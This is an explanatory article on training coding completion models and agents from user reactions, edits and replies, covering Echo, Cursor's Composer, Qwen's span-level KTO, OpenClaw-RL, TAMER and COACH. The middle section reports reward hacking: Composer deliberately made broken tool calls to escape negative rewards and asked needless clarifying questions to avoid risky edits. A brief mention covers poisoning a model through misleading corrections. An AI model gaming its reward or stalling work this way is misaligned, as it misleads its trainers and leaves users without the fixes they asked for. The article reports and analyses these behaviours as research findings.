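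A company with unpaired labels could also train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the user's answer by giving each output a score s. Training lowers −log σ(s) for a yes and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a no, which raises the scores of accepted outputs and lowers those of rejected ones. A policy gradient method can then train the coding model, using the score as its reward. The reward model can score millions of new outputs that no user has seen, whereas KTO learns only from outputs that users have already judged. However, these scores are predictions, and they are least reliable for code unlike any that users have judged.

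Augment, another maker of coding assistants, built a reward model from a broader record of behaviour. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, explains that asking developers to choose between two completions would disrupt their work. The company instead recorded sequences of text changes from its own staff and from open-source developers who had opted in. This let it train the reward model on 100 times more data than it had in valid pairs. On Augment's internal benchmark, the completion model improved about as much as it would have from doubling in size. In a separate chart from Augment Code, the method improved the model's win rate by 1.3%, compared with 1.5% for a better base model and 2.6% for letting the model see the developer's recent edits.

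### The developer's final code as the target

A reward or a label doesn't give the model the right answer, `sum(shipping)`. But the developer typed it a moment later, and Tencent collects such code for the completion model in CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately do without thumbs buttons. They reason that developers are responsible for the result and will keep changing a bad suggestion until the code is right, so the finished code contains the knowledge the model lacked.

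That code is hard to find in a stream of keystrokes. Each request from the editor includes the text before the cursor, called the prefix, and the text after it, called the suffix. In the shop's file, the prefix ends with `total = subtotal +` and the suffix begins on the next line. Echo treats the two as fixed markers and tracks the text between them through later requests. When the developer moves to another file or changes one of the markers, Echo takes whatever text is between them as the final code.

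By then the gap may contain much more than one suggestion should. The shop's developer might have added sales tax and a line for the receipt before leaving the file. A second language model therefore trims the text to the piece needed when the request was made, here `sum(shipping)`, and is instructed not to alter its logic. Another check removes examples in which the context and the target conflict, such as new code recorded while the developer seemed to be deleting things. Echo also discards code with syntax errors, passwords or personal information.

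Tencent then adjusts the mix of training examples. Some have empty targets, because sometimes the model should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best results came from one empty target for every ten with code. A larger share of empty targets made the model too reluctant to suggest anything. Echo also cuts back on trivial endings such as closing brackets, on very long passages, and on surprising edits that look like pasted text. It includes more medium-length blocks, where Dong and colleagues expect to find the most useful knowledge.

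The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the developer's final code instead of an ideal response written by an expert. The loss is −log π(final code | prefix, suffix), so training raises the probability of that code. This also lowers the probability of `shipping[0]` somewhat, but only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one.

At Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people a day used the tool, the acceptance rate rose over five months from 25.7%, with a model fine-tuned on conventional data, to 35.7%. The team kept improving its extraction and filtering during that time, so the rise reflects the whole process and possibly also changes in users or their projects. The share of code written by the model grew far less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, possibly because trimming the targets led to shorter suggestions, which developers can accept more readily but which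 add less code.

Echo also worked for users outside Tencent, although the training data came from Tencent's own developers. Their acceptance rate was 25.01% for the conventionally trained model and 37.55% for the Echo model, and the share of code written by the model rose from 36.05% to 40.58%. Acceptance improved in every group of programming languages, for example from 24.8% to 41.8% in Python and from 28.6% to 38.3% in Java.

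Dong and colleagues also found that performance generally rose as they increased the training data from 30,000 to 200,000 Python examples, with no plateau, apart from some outliers that they attribute to unstable training. But they measured performance with BLEU, which scores how closely the output's wording matches a reference, and correct code can look quite different from the reference. We therefore can't use this experiment to predict how much further developers' acceptance would rise with more data.

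The weakest assumption in Echo is that the code a developer leaves behind is correct. The shop's developer approved an edit that charged for only one address and discovered the mistake ten minutes later. If that edit had come from a completion, and the developer had moved on to the test file before noticing the mistake, Echo would have closed the gap and saved the faulty code as a target. Dong and colleagues recognise a related problem with quick hacks, which developers may leave in place because they are good enough for now.

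A company can use the same edit to train a model in several ways. With both `shipping[0]` and `sum(shipping)` in the record, it has a losing and a winning output for DPO, and the winning output is also a target for fine-tuning. It could also count the characters the developer changed and train the model to reduce that number. *Principled Fine-Tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* theoretically analyzes this kind of data, in which one edit provides all three signals.

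### What GitHub and Zed take from their users

GitHub compares completion models by accepted and retained characters, which measures how much of each suggestion developers accept and then keep. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a new model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub had originally optimised Copilot for acceptance alone, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It does not describe retained characters as training data, although they look like a natural training signal. In training, GitHub rewarded code that compiled, fitted the project's style, stayed on task and saved effort.

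GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. The model performed worse than a general-purpose model with no special training. It tended not to edit unfinished lines and often made no edits at all. Pull requests contain the final code but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when the right choice was to make no edit. Echo avoids part of this problem because its prefix and suffix come from the unfinished file at the moment of the request.

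GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of volunteers inside the company and fine-tuned the model on a small, carefully selected set of them, which produced its first successful version. Fine-tuning could teach the model what a good edit looked like but could not explicitly teach it what made an edit bad, so GitHub used reinforcement learning with the AI grader to do that. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, continues this approach with a yes-or-no reward that comes from an AI model.

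GitHub can also train on users' reactions, since its interaction data includes the suggestions they accepted or modified. GitHub doesn't specify whether it trains its models to imitate that code, uses the acceptances as labels, or uses the data in some other way.

To train Zeta2, its edit-prediction model, Zed collected nearly 100,000 starting points, such as the cursor's position and the recent edits, from people working on open-source projects who had opted in. It discarded what they did next and had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write the edits that Zeta2 learned to reproduce. Zed had previously tried to reconstruct editing sessions from finished code, but the reconstructions lacked the typos and changes of mind found in real work.

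Zeta2's acceptance rate is 30% better than that of its predecessor, which Zed had trained on only about 500 examples. Having a larger model supply the answers also caused an error that users' own edits might have prevented. The larger model tended to delete whatever someone had just typed, as if it were a mistake, and Zed had to rewrite the model's instructions many times to stop this. Zed uses accepts and rejects at the end of the process, when the acceptance rate is its main guide to whether a new version is ready for everyone.

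### Why old answers fit a new model badly

The policy gradient formula averages over outputs from the model being trained, which are called on-policy data. A single update changes the model's probabilities, so the yes/no answers already in the log now refer to an earlier version's outputs and are off-policy. This is largely why Cursor releases new versions so often.

Suppose that in some situation the old model suggests A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the new model suggests each 50% of the time. Out of the old model's 1,000 logged suggestions, developers accepted 270 of the 900 As and 60 of the 100 Bs, which is 33% overall. The new model should do better because it suggests the more popular B more often. The company can estimate its acceptance rate by weighting each record by the new model's probability of making that suggestion divided by the old model's. Each A then counts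 about 0.56 times and each B five times, which gives an estimated acceptance rate of 45%.

Two-thirds of the accepts in the corrected estimate come from only 100 showings of B, so a few lucky accepts would distort it. If the new model prefers C, which the old model never offered, no weighting can help, because the log contains no answers about C.

The data has a similar gap where the old model showed no suggestion. The user had nothing to accept or reject, and a reward of 0 doesn't indicate whether a suggestion would have been welcome. A model that has learned not to make suggestions in test files, for example, will stop collecting the feedback that could correct it. The randomness in a policy gradient method helps somewhat, because the model will occasionally show a suggestion it would usually withhold. Each of these extra suggestions interrupts the user, so a company has reason to keep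 them rare.

KTO and DPO can train on old logs without any weighting, but they can't make up for what the logs lack. If the new model would never suggest `shipping[0]` anyway, training it on a thousand old rejections of that suggestion helps very little. Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO could also work on fresh outputs from the model in training, but left that for later research. Echo's data probably stays useful longer, because it records what the developer types whether or not the model made a suggestion, and `sum(shipping)` remains a good answer for any version of the model. The old model still has some influence on this data, because any suggestion a developer accepts and keeps becomes part of the final code.

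An old answer may also reflect a product that no longer exists. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor. The company that supplied the data suspected that its model, trained on older code, had fallen behind as the editor and its libraries changed. When Microsoft's teams stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again, without changing their model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. At Zed, explicit rejections fell by 4.1% after a change of output format that also made predictions faster. Some of the noes in an old log are therefore complaints about timing or repetition, and treating them all as judgments of the code would train a model incorrectly.

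Microsoft's teams use such logs more cautiously, to test new models. They assembled equal numbers of past situations in which users had accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none, and they run each new model on them. The new suggestion usually differs from the old one, so the user's recorded reaction doesn't apply to it directly. Instead, an AI judge considers both suggestions and the reaction, and estimates whether the user would have accepted the new one. The teams also compare how often the new model makes no suggestion where users had rejected one with how often it makes none where they had accepted one. They use these results to choose which models to try with real users, who then respond to the new model's own suggestions.

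## Can user reactions train an agent over whole sessions?

Unlike a completion model, an agent may read ten files, change three of them and run the tests before its user reacts, usually by sending another message. In 2026, Cursor, Alibaba's Qwen team and two other research groups nevertheless described ways to train agents on these reactions.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains Composer, its own agent model, mainly on simulated coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but the user is much harder to simulate. They describe how Cursor extended its method for Tab to Composer, so that the agent also learns from real users.

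The editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and calculates new weights for the model. It then runs the new version on its own tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

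Users received these versions through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the number of users. If the changes are relative, and 10% of responses used to draw a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be about 9.7%, or three fewer per 1,000 responses. Some of that drop could come from the shorter wait, since people who wait less may also complain less. And if the rewards came from much the same signals, which seems likely, the test shows that training improved the signals it optimized, but it is weaker evidence that the code got better.

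Cursor would need roughly 150,000 responses from each version to detect a fall from 10% to 9.7% by the usual statistical standards. Training also needs a lot of data at every update, because most complaints have little to do with whatever small change would improve the model. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that they need large batches to make progress. A company with a few thousand users could copy the software but would struggle to get the same results.

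Timing may also become a problem. Most of Composer's tasks are short, so a user typically responds within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work longer in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Their feedback would then be clearer, because they would be judging a complete result, but each five-hour cycle would collect less of it.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

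During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid a negative reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

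Training could make an agent more likely to produce broken calls on hard tasks if attempts containing them are left out of the training data. Suppose an honest attempt at such a task earns +1 one time in five and −1 otherwise. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Nothing directly lowers the probability of a broken call, so it rises as honest attempts become less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

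The second trick is harder to tell from good behaviour. Cursor wants Composer to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. The shop's developer, for example, would have welcomed a question about whether an order to two addresses needs two shipping charges. But part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose anything for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk of the reward meant that asking remained the safer choice however seldom Composer edited. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though it hasn't published the new formula.

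Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because the developer is typing anyway and loses little when no suggestion appears. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a needless question has lost time and still has the bug. A reward for an agent therefore has to penalize inaction without penalizing the questions that users are glad to get.

### Verdicts in engineers' replies

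Cursor publishes little about how it turns a user's response into a number. The Qwen team gives far more detail in *The Verification Horizon*, which treats the user as the verifier, the judge of whether the agent did what it was asked. Its data covers 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 rounds from senior software engineers at the company, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds, and 90% within eight.

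A language model, Qwen-Plus, read each conversation and classified each user reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous response. Qwen told the model to cite the user's own words as evidence, to choose "neutral" when the signal was ambiguous, and to count a message with both praise and criticism as negative. Under these rules, "OK" is neutral both on its own and when followed by an unrelated task.

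After the opening rounds, which only describe the task, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Qwen attributes the imbalance between negative and positive replies to people usually moving on to the next request when the work is right and speaking up when it is wrong. Complaints were also easier for the judge model to recognise, with high confidence in 81.8% of its negative labels and 18.7% of its neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the request, 21.1% misunderstandings, 4.9% inefficiency and 2.1% communication.

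The judge model recorded separately whether each verdict was fair. In one of Qwen's worked examples, another program has locked a file, and the user scolds the assistant for failing to read it. The verdict is negative and the fairness label is "unreasonable", because the assistant couldn't have unlocked the file. In another, the assistant writes a function that calls itself forever, and the user, who has looked only at the function's first line, says it looks fine. That verdict is positive but also labeled unreasonable, and under Qwen's instructions, it can't be used as an example of good work. If there were only one label, the judge model's opinion of the code could replace the user's, so the separate fairness label lets Qwen preserve what the user said and still discard unfair verdicts or give them less weight.

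Qwen reports that 98.9% of the verdicts were reasonable, and that users blamed the assistant unfairly in about 0.8% of the negative verdicts. These figures don't measure how often users were right about the code.

The judge model was given only the conversation, with tool calls summarized. It could have marked the developer's thumbs-up for the shipping fix as unfair only by detecting a bug that both the developer and the tests had missed. The label is probably more reliable for identifying misplaced blame than misplaced approval.

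Qwen also checked the replies against a verdict on each whole conversation. On average, 60.8% of replies were negative in failed conversations, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge model assigned both kinds of label after reading the same text, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Training on one response at a time

The Qwen team decided against training a reward model on these verdicts because it expected a stronger agent to learn to exploit differences between the reward model's scores and what users wanted. Instead, the team compared three ways of using the conversations directly.

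Plain supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate everything the assistant wrote, whatever the user thought of it. Reweighted fine-tuning does the same, but multiplies the loss by 1.2 for responses with a positive verdict, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. It still makes responses with a negative verdict more likely, but by less than the others.

Span-level KTO can make a rejected response less likely. A span is a stretch of the assistant's output with a single verdict, normally the complete response to one user message. For each span S, training adds up the changes in probability of all its tokens:

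r(S) = Σ log( π(token | everything before it) / π_ref(token | everything before it) )

This r(S) replaces r in the KTO loss. Qwen uses a running average of r over recent spans as the reference point. It excludes neutral spans from the KTO loss and instead trains the model to imitate them.

Adding up so many tokens makes r large. If a span has 1,000 tokens and each becomes 5% more likely, r is about 49. At the usual β of 0.1, that span would have almost no influence. Qwen got its best results with β at 0.01, where the same span has about 94% of the maximum influence.

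The table shows results on SWE-bench, a family of tests in which an agent fixes problems in real software projects, and OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions that come with its working environment.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Reweighted | Span-level KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Average of three SWE-bench tests | 41.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
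| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

The largest gain was on Aone-bench, the company's internal software engineering test, where span-level KTO scored 28.1% and plain fine-tuning scored 14.8%. The training data came from the same company, so the model may have learned its tools and conventions. This familiarity can't easily explain the whole difference, though, because plain fine-tuning used the same conversations.

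The advantage over reweighting depends on choosing β well. With β at 0.02, the average on the three SWE-bench tests fell to 43.8%, slightly below the reweighted model's 44.4%. Qwen compared the settings on the same tests it used for the final results, which probably inflates the best setting's score a little.

Qwen's results also conflict with the advice from Ethayarajh and colleagues about unbalanced data. With nearly six negative spans for each positive one, their rule would weight each negative span at roughly 0.12 to 0.18, relative to 1 for a positive span. Qwen tried weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and the average score rose with each increase, from 40.5% to 42.2%. Complaints about an agent's work may be more informative than rejected completions or disliked chat answers, because most complaints identify something that went wrong.

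In a further comparison, a model graded the agents' behavior on SWE-bench Verified for six kinds of fault, on a scale from 0 to 4. On tasks the agents solved, span-level KTO improved the grades by 0.5% to 6.8%. On tasks they failed, it improved the efficiency grade by 34.5% and the communication grade by 26.5%. The agent made fewer pointless retries and explained its difficulties more clearly. Someone waiting for the agent would notice these improvements, but a test that checks only whether the final code works would not measure them.

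### Why deleting the rejected work made the model worse

When Qwen deleted the responses users disliked and trained a model to imitate the rest, the average on the three SWE-bench tests fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Removing all the conversations that ended in failure or abandonment also brought no significant gain. Qwen then tried keeping negative spans at reduced weights, but only a weight of 0.8 beat plain fine-tuning.

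Qwen's explanation is that rejected responses still contain much worth learning. In the shop's session, the response that drew the complaint about two-address orders also correctly diagnosed the double charge. Deleting the response loses the diagnosis along with the faulty edit. Rejected responses probably also come from harder tasks on average, so deleting them would leave easier examples.

This doesn't explain the whole pattern. A weight of 0.5 keeps half the influence of the useful material, yet it gave 35.1%, even lower than deleting the responses altogether. Some of the variation may be chance, but a reliable method would be less sensitive to the exact weight.

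Lowering the probability of rejected responses helps, even though leaving them out does harm. A plausible explanation is that the model still learns ordinary steps, such as opening a file or running a test, from the neutral responses, which make up most of the data. The KTO loss may then mainly suppress what is peculiar to the rejected work. Qwen's experiments don't test this explanation.

### Learning from the correction as well as the score

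The complaint "Orders to two addresses need two shipping charges" contains a verdict and a correction, but span-level KTO uses only the verdict. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to use both. Its system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it.

A judge model scores each action +1, 0 or −1 based on what follows it, either the user's reply or the result of a tool call. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply or result, it also writes the correction as a hint of one to three sentences. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while an error message that points to a particular line can produce both a score and a hint.

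The score works as a reward. To use the hint, the system adds it to the original prompt and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token with the hint. Training then moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities. For the shop, the hint might be "Keep one shipping charge for each address." Suppose that, at the point where the agent wrote the faulty edit, the hint raises the probability of the token that begins a correct version from 10% to 70%. Training makes that token more likely in the same situation without the hint. The two log probabilities differ by about 1.9, but the system caps the difference at 1 because very large differences made training unstable.

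Wang and colleagues tested the method with three simulated users, each played by a language model, who worked on grade-school mathematics homework. The student disliked answers that looked machine-written, with bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and the teacher wanted friendly ones. None stated their preference in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first response met the user's preference three times in a row.

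| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and correction | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Correction only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training on corrections alone was slow because many replies don't contain one. Adding corrections to scores helped considerably, but only when the hints were well chosen. The system normally generates three hints and picks the one that changes the model's existing probabilities least. In a test with a larger model, training with randomly picked hints took 16.1 sessions, slightly more than the 15.8 for scores alone. For a single user, the full method was no faster than a memory tool, which stores information about the user and leaves the model unchanged.

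These preferences concern style, and a program can check them by looking for bold text or counting tokens. The experiment can't show whether real developers' replies would teach a model to write correct code. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on more demanding tasks, using tool results and changes on the screen instead of replies. Scoring each step as well as the final result raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a computer through its screen. They tested the second agent on tasks from its training set.

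Their judge model also follows different rules from Qwen's. Qwen treats a preference the user hadn't stated before, such as session-based authentication, as neutral. Wang and colleagues instruct their judge model to treat every request for a change as negative, and to give +1 when the user simply moves on, which Qwen would usually call neutral. The same conversation could therefore get mostly neutral labels under Qwen's rules and mostly positive ones under Wang and colleagues' rules. Qwen's figure of 76.6% neutral replies depends on its labeling instructions as well as on how its engineers replied.

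Learning continuously from users has risks that training on old logs can reduce. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could poison the model with misleading corrections, and that a model trained on one person's conversations may absorb private information and become a target for attackers. They recommend stronger data filtering but don't test any.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor used hints in a similar way to train a later version of its agent. One attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and trains the model on that turn alone. It also used this technique to improve coding style and communication. Cursor writes these hints for behaviour it wants to change and doesn't say that any come from users. It also trained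 Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

Cursor says that it has since trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from developers' interactions with agents. A model can learn from such records by predicting the text, without treating any user reaction as a judgment of the agent's work. SpaceX has now completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

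### Does it matter what the user said?

Any of these methods might improve a model for reasons unrelated to the content of the reactions, because giving responses different rewards changes training even if the rewards are arbitrary. Zhao, Wen and colleagues tested this with customer-service agents and simulated customers (*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, 2026).

Their comparison model learned only from whether each conversation ended with the right changes in the company's database. If the agent made a poor proposal, the customer objected and the agent recovered, every step received the same credit. The new method added a second term:

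credit for a response = credit for the final result + λ × credit for the customer's next reaction

Confirming a step or supplying requested information counted as +1, and challenging a solution or changing the goal counted as −1. Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 or below so that the final result would usually matter more.

Across nine sets of tasks, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. The gain depended on both the content of the reactions and their position in the conversation. It disappeared in a separate run with the smaller model in which the reactions' signs were assigned at random. It also disappeared when each reaction was moved by one turn, so that it applied to the wrong response.

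Most of the improvement came from telecom support, where the customer has to carry out steps on their own device. Without the two telecom sets, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. The reactions were also unusually clean because the simulator privately recorded whether the customer meant to confirm, object or change their mind, and the training used that record. With real developers, a company would have to infer the intention from their words, as Qwen did.

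### What the buttons add

The signals in these experiments were mostly replies, tool results and what happened to the code. Cursor mentions edits that persist and dissatisfied follow-ups, but it doesn't list everything in Composer's reward, which might also include thumbs ratings. None of the four groups compared a model trained with answers to feedback prompts against the same model trained without them, so their gains can't be attributed to those answers.

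In this evidence, the closest thing to yes/no answers is a set of typed replies. Qwen's examples of positive replies include "do it" and "yes, create a new .md", which approve something the assistant proposed. A developer could have given the same answer by pressing a key at a permission prompt. But Qwen doesn't separately report how much these approvals contributed, and they are among the 3.5% of replies that were positive.

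A click could be most useful at the end of a conversation. Qwen's method judges each response by the user's next message, and the last response has none. Across 125,528 conversations and 535,737 rounds, about 23% of the responses therefore go unjudged, including many that delivered the finished work. If the shop's developer fixed the two-address bug by hand and closed the editor, a "bad" in the session survey might be the only sign that the agent had failed.

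A company that had both replies and ratings for the same sessions could test this by training one model on the replies alone and another on both, then comparing them on new tasks. It would also need to train a third model with the ratings shuffled, as Zhao and colleagues did with reactions, to check that any improvement came from the users' actual ratings.

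## Does a yes judge the next step or the whole task?

A "bad" in the session survey can show that an agent failed, but not which decision went wrong. At each step, an agent makes a choice, such as which file to open, what to change, or whether to run the tests or ask a question. Training adjusts the probabilities of those choices, so a company has to decide which choices a click applies to.

The shop's developer said yes to an edit that dropped every shipping charge after the first. That yes might be a next-step judgement, meaning that editing this function was sensible at that point. It might express satisfaction with the progress so far. If the developer had tried the checkout first, it might be an outcome judgement of the finished fix. These readings differ in task horizon, which is how far ahead a decision or judgement looks, and they can reward opposite behaviour.

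### A quick patch or a test first

Suppose an agent can start fixing a bug in two ways. It can patch the line that looks wrong, or it can first write a failing test, a short program that reproduces the bug and should pass once the bug is fixed. In this invented example, developers say yes to the patch 90% of the time, but only 30% of the tasks that start with a patch get finished. They say yes to the test only 60% of the time, because they asked for a fix and got another file to read, but 80% of the tasks that start with a test get finished.

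If each yes gives a reward of 1 and each no gives 0, the patch averages 0.9 and the test 0.6, so training teaches the agent to patch. If only a finished task gives a reward of 1, the patch averages 0.3 and the test 0.8, so training teaches the agent to write the test.

Adding up all the yeses in a task makes things worse, because an agent that needs more attempts can get more approval. Suppose the developer asks again after each failure, and the agent repeats its approach with the same odds. An agent that patches needs 3.3 attempts on average and gets 3 yeses, while one that starts with a test needs 1.25 attempts and gets 0.75 yeses.

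| What earns the reward | Patch | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| A yes to the step | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Every yes until the task is finished | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| A finished task | 0.3 | 0.8 |

### One no after forty steps

Rewarding only finished tasks favours the right choice here, but it gives the agent very little information about each step. Suppose a session has 40 steps, of which 39 were sensible and one was wrong, and the developer answers "no" at the end. With a reward of −1 for the whole session, the policy gradient method changes the model in the direction

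−1 × [ ∇ log π(step 1) + ∇ log π(step 2) + … + ∇ log π(step 40) ]

Every step has the same multiplier, so training lowers the probability of all 40 steps, including the 39 good ones. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a good or bad result.

Comparing many sessions can solve this problem. Suppose the wrong step occurs in one session in ten, and those sessions always get a "no", while the others get a "yes" 80% of the time. With +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, the average reward is 0.44. A common refinement subtracts that average from every reward. The wrong step then averages −1.44, and the sensible alternative averages +0.16. Opening the checkout file is equally common in good and bad sessions, so its rewards and unfair penalties cancel out, and it averages 0.

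The number of sessions this takes depends on how much the step changes the chance of finishing the task. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about a dozen sessions of each kind to tell a 30% chance from an 80% chance. To tell 62% from 60%, it would need about 9,300 of each. A mistake that depends on how one shop charges for shipping may never come up that often.

Cursor describes the same difficulty in training Composer 2.5, where the final reward is a noisy signal of where an attempt went wrong. Qwen reduced the problem by judging each response separately, though one response can still contain dozens of actions.

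### Trainers who think ahead

Credit assignment would be much easier if people's feedback on a step already accounted for its consequences. Knox and Stone (2009) built a method called TAMER on that idea in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches an agent and presses one key to approve of what it just did or another to disapprove. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the press labels the action directly.

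A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the feedback it expects later, because each press is supposed to already account for the action's later effects. After a press of value h, the method adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). If the trainer doesn't press anything, Ĥ stays the same, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. RLinf's completion plug-in, by contrast, records ten seconds of silence as a rejection.

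Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and in the third game their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. In Knox and Stone's comparison with published results, the best of the other methods cleared about 5 lines by then, and the rest had learned almost nothing. But some methods that learned from the game's own score eventually did far better. One cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

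Tetris suits this kind of training because a player can see at once where each piece has landed. In a second task, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. Knox and Stone therefore spread the feedback from each button press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, about three actions. The shop's developer, by contrast, discovered the two-address bug ten minutes after approving the fix. Knox and Stone left open how to adapt TAMER to tasks where the trainer can't see some of the behaviour or where its results come late. Coding agents often have both problems.

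The 90% and 60% approval rates in the patch-or-test example come from developers who don't think ahead. TAMER would learn those preferences accurately and choose the patch. If developers considered the whole task, they would approve the test more often, and TAMER would choose it instead.

### Praise for doing better than usual

People may also judge a step by comparing it with what they have come to expect from the agent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose a method called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

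A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive if the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

In the patch-or-test example, let Q be the chance of finishing the task after a given action. An agent that patches 90% of the time and writes a test 10% of the time has V = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. An agent that patches 10% of the time and writes a test 90% of the time has V = 0.75. The table adds a third action, reading the rest of the checkout code before patching, which has Q = 0.5. Both agents do this so rarely that it hardly affects V.

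| Action | Advantage for the agent that usually patches | Advantage for the agent that usually tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Read more, then patch | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Test first | +0.45 | +0.05 |

Once the agent routinely writes tests, writing one earns much less praise. Reading more and then patching is now judged bad instead of good, even though the action and its results are the same.

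MacGlashan and colleagues looked for this effect by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green squares. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and +50 (generous praise). The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog showed the "alright" behaviour, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour.

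The first step of the third round was identical in all three groups, but its score averaged +9.8 from trainers who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. This is direct evidence that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour. The −18.3 score fits the advantage formula less well, because an alright dog that repeats its usual behaviour should score about 0. Perhaps those trainers were punishing the dog for failing to improve.

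If feedback equals the advantage, COACH can use it in place of the reward in the policy gradient formula. Each update then improves long-term results on average, even though the feedback covers only one step. To give such feedback, the trainer must know roughly how the agent usually behaves, and can learn this only by watching it.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot, using a method that lets the trainer choose how far back a reward reaches. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. A +1 reward had half as much effect on an action taken about half a second earlier as on the latest one, while a +4 reward's effect took nearly four minutes to fall by half. The trainer could use one button to praise the latest movement and another to praise everything that led up to it. Coding assistants also have separate controls for rating a response and a session, but users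 can't specify how many of the agent's steps their answer covers.

The robot learned all five of its tasks with COACH, each in under two minutes, although the trainer was one of the researchers. With TAMER, the robot tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then later gave it a single reward for the same behaviour. TAMER treated the smaller reward as a lower score for staying still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise makes the robot more likely to repeat the behaviour.

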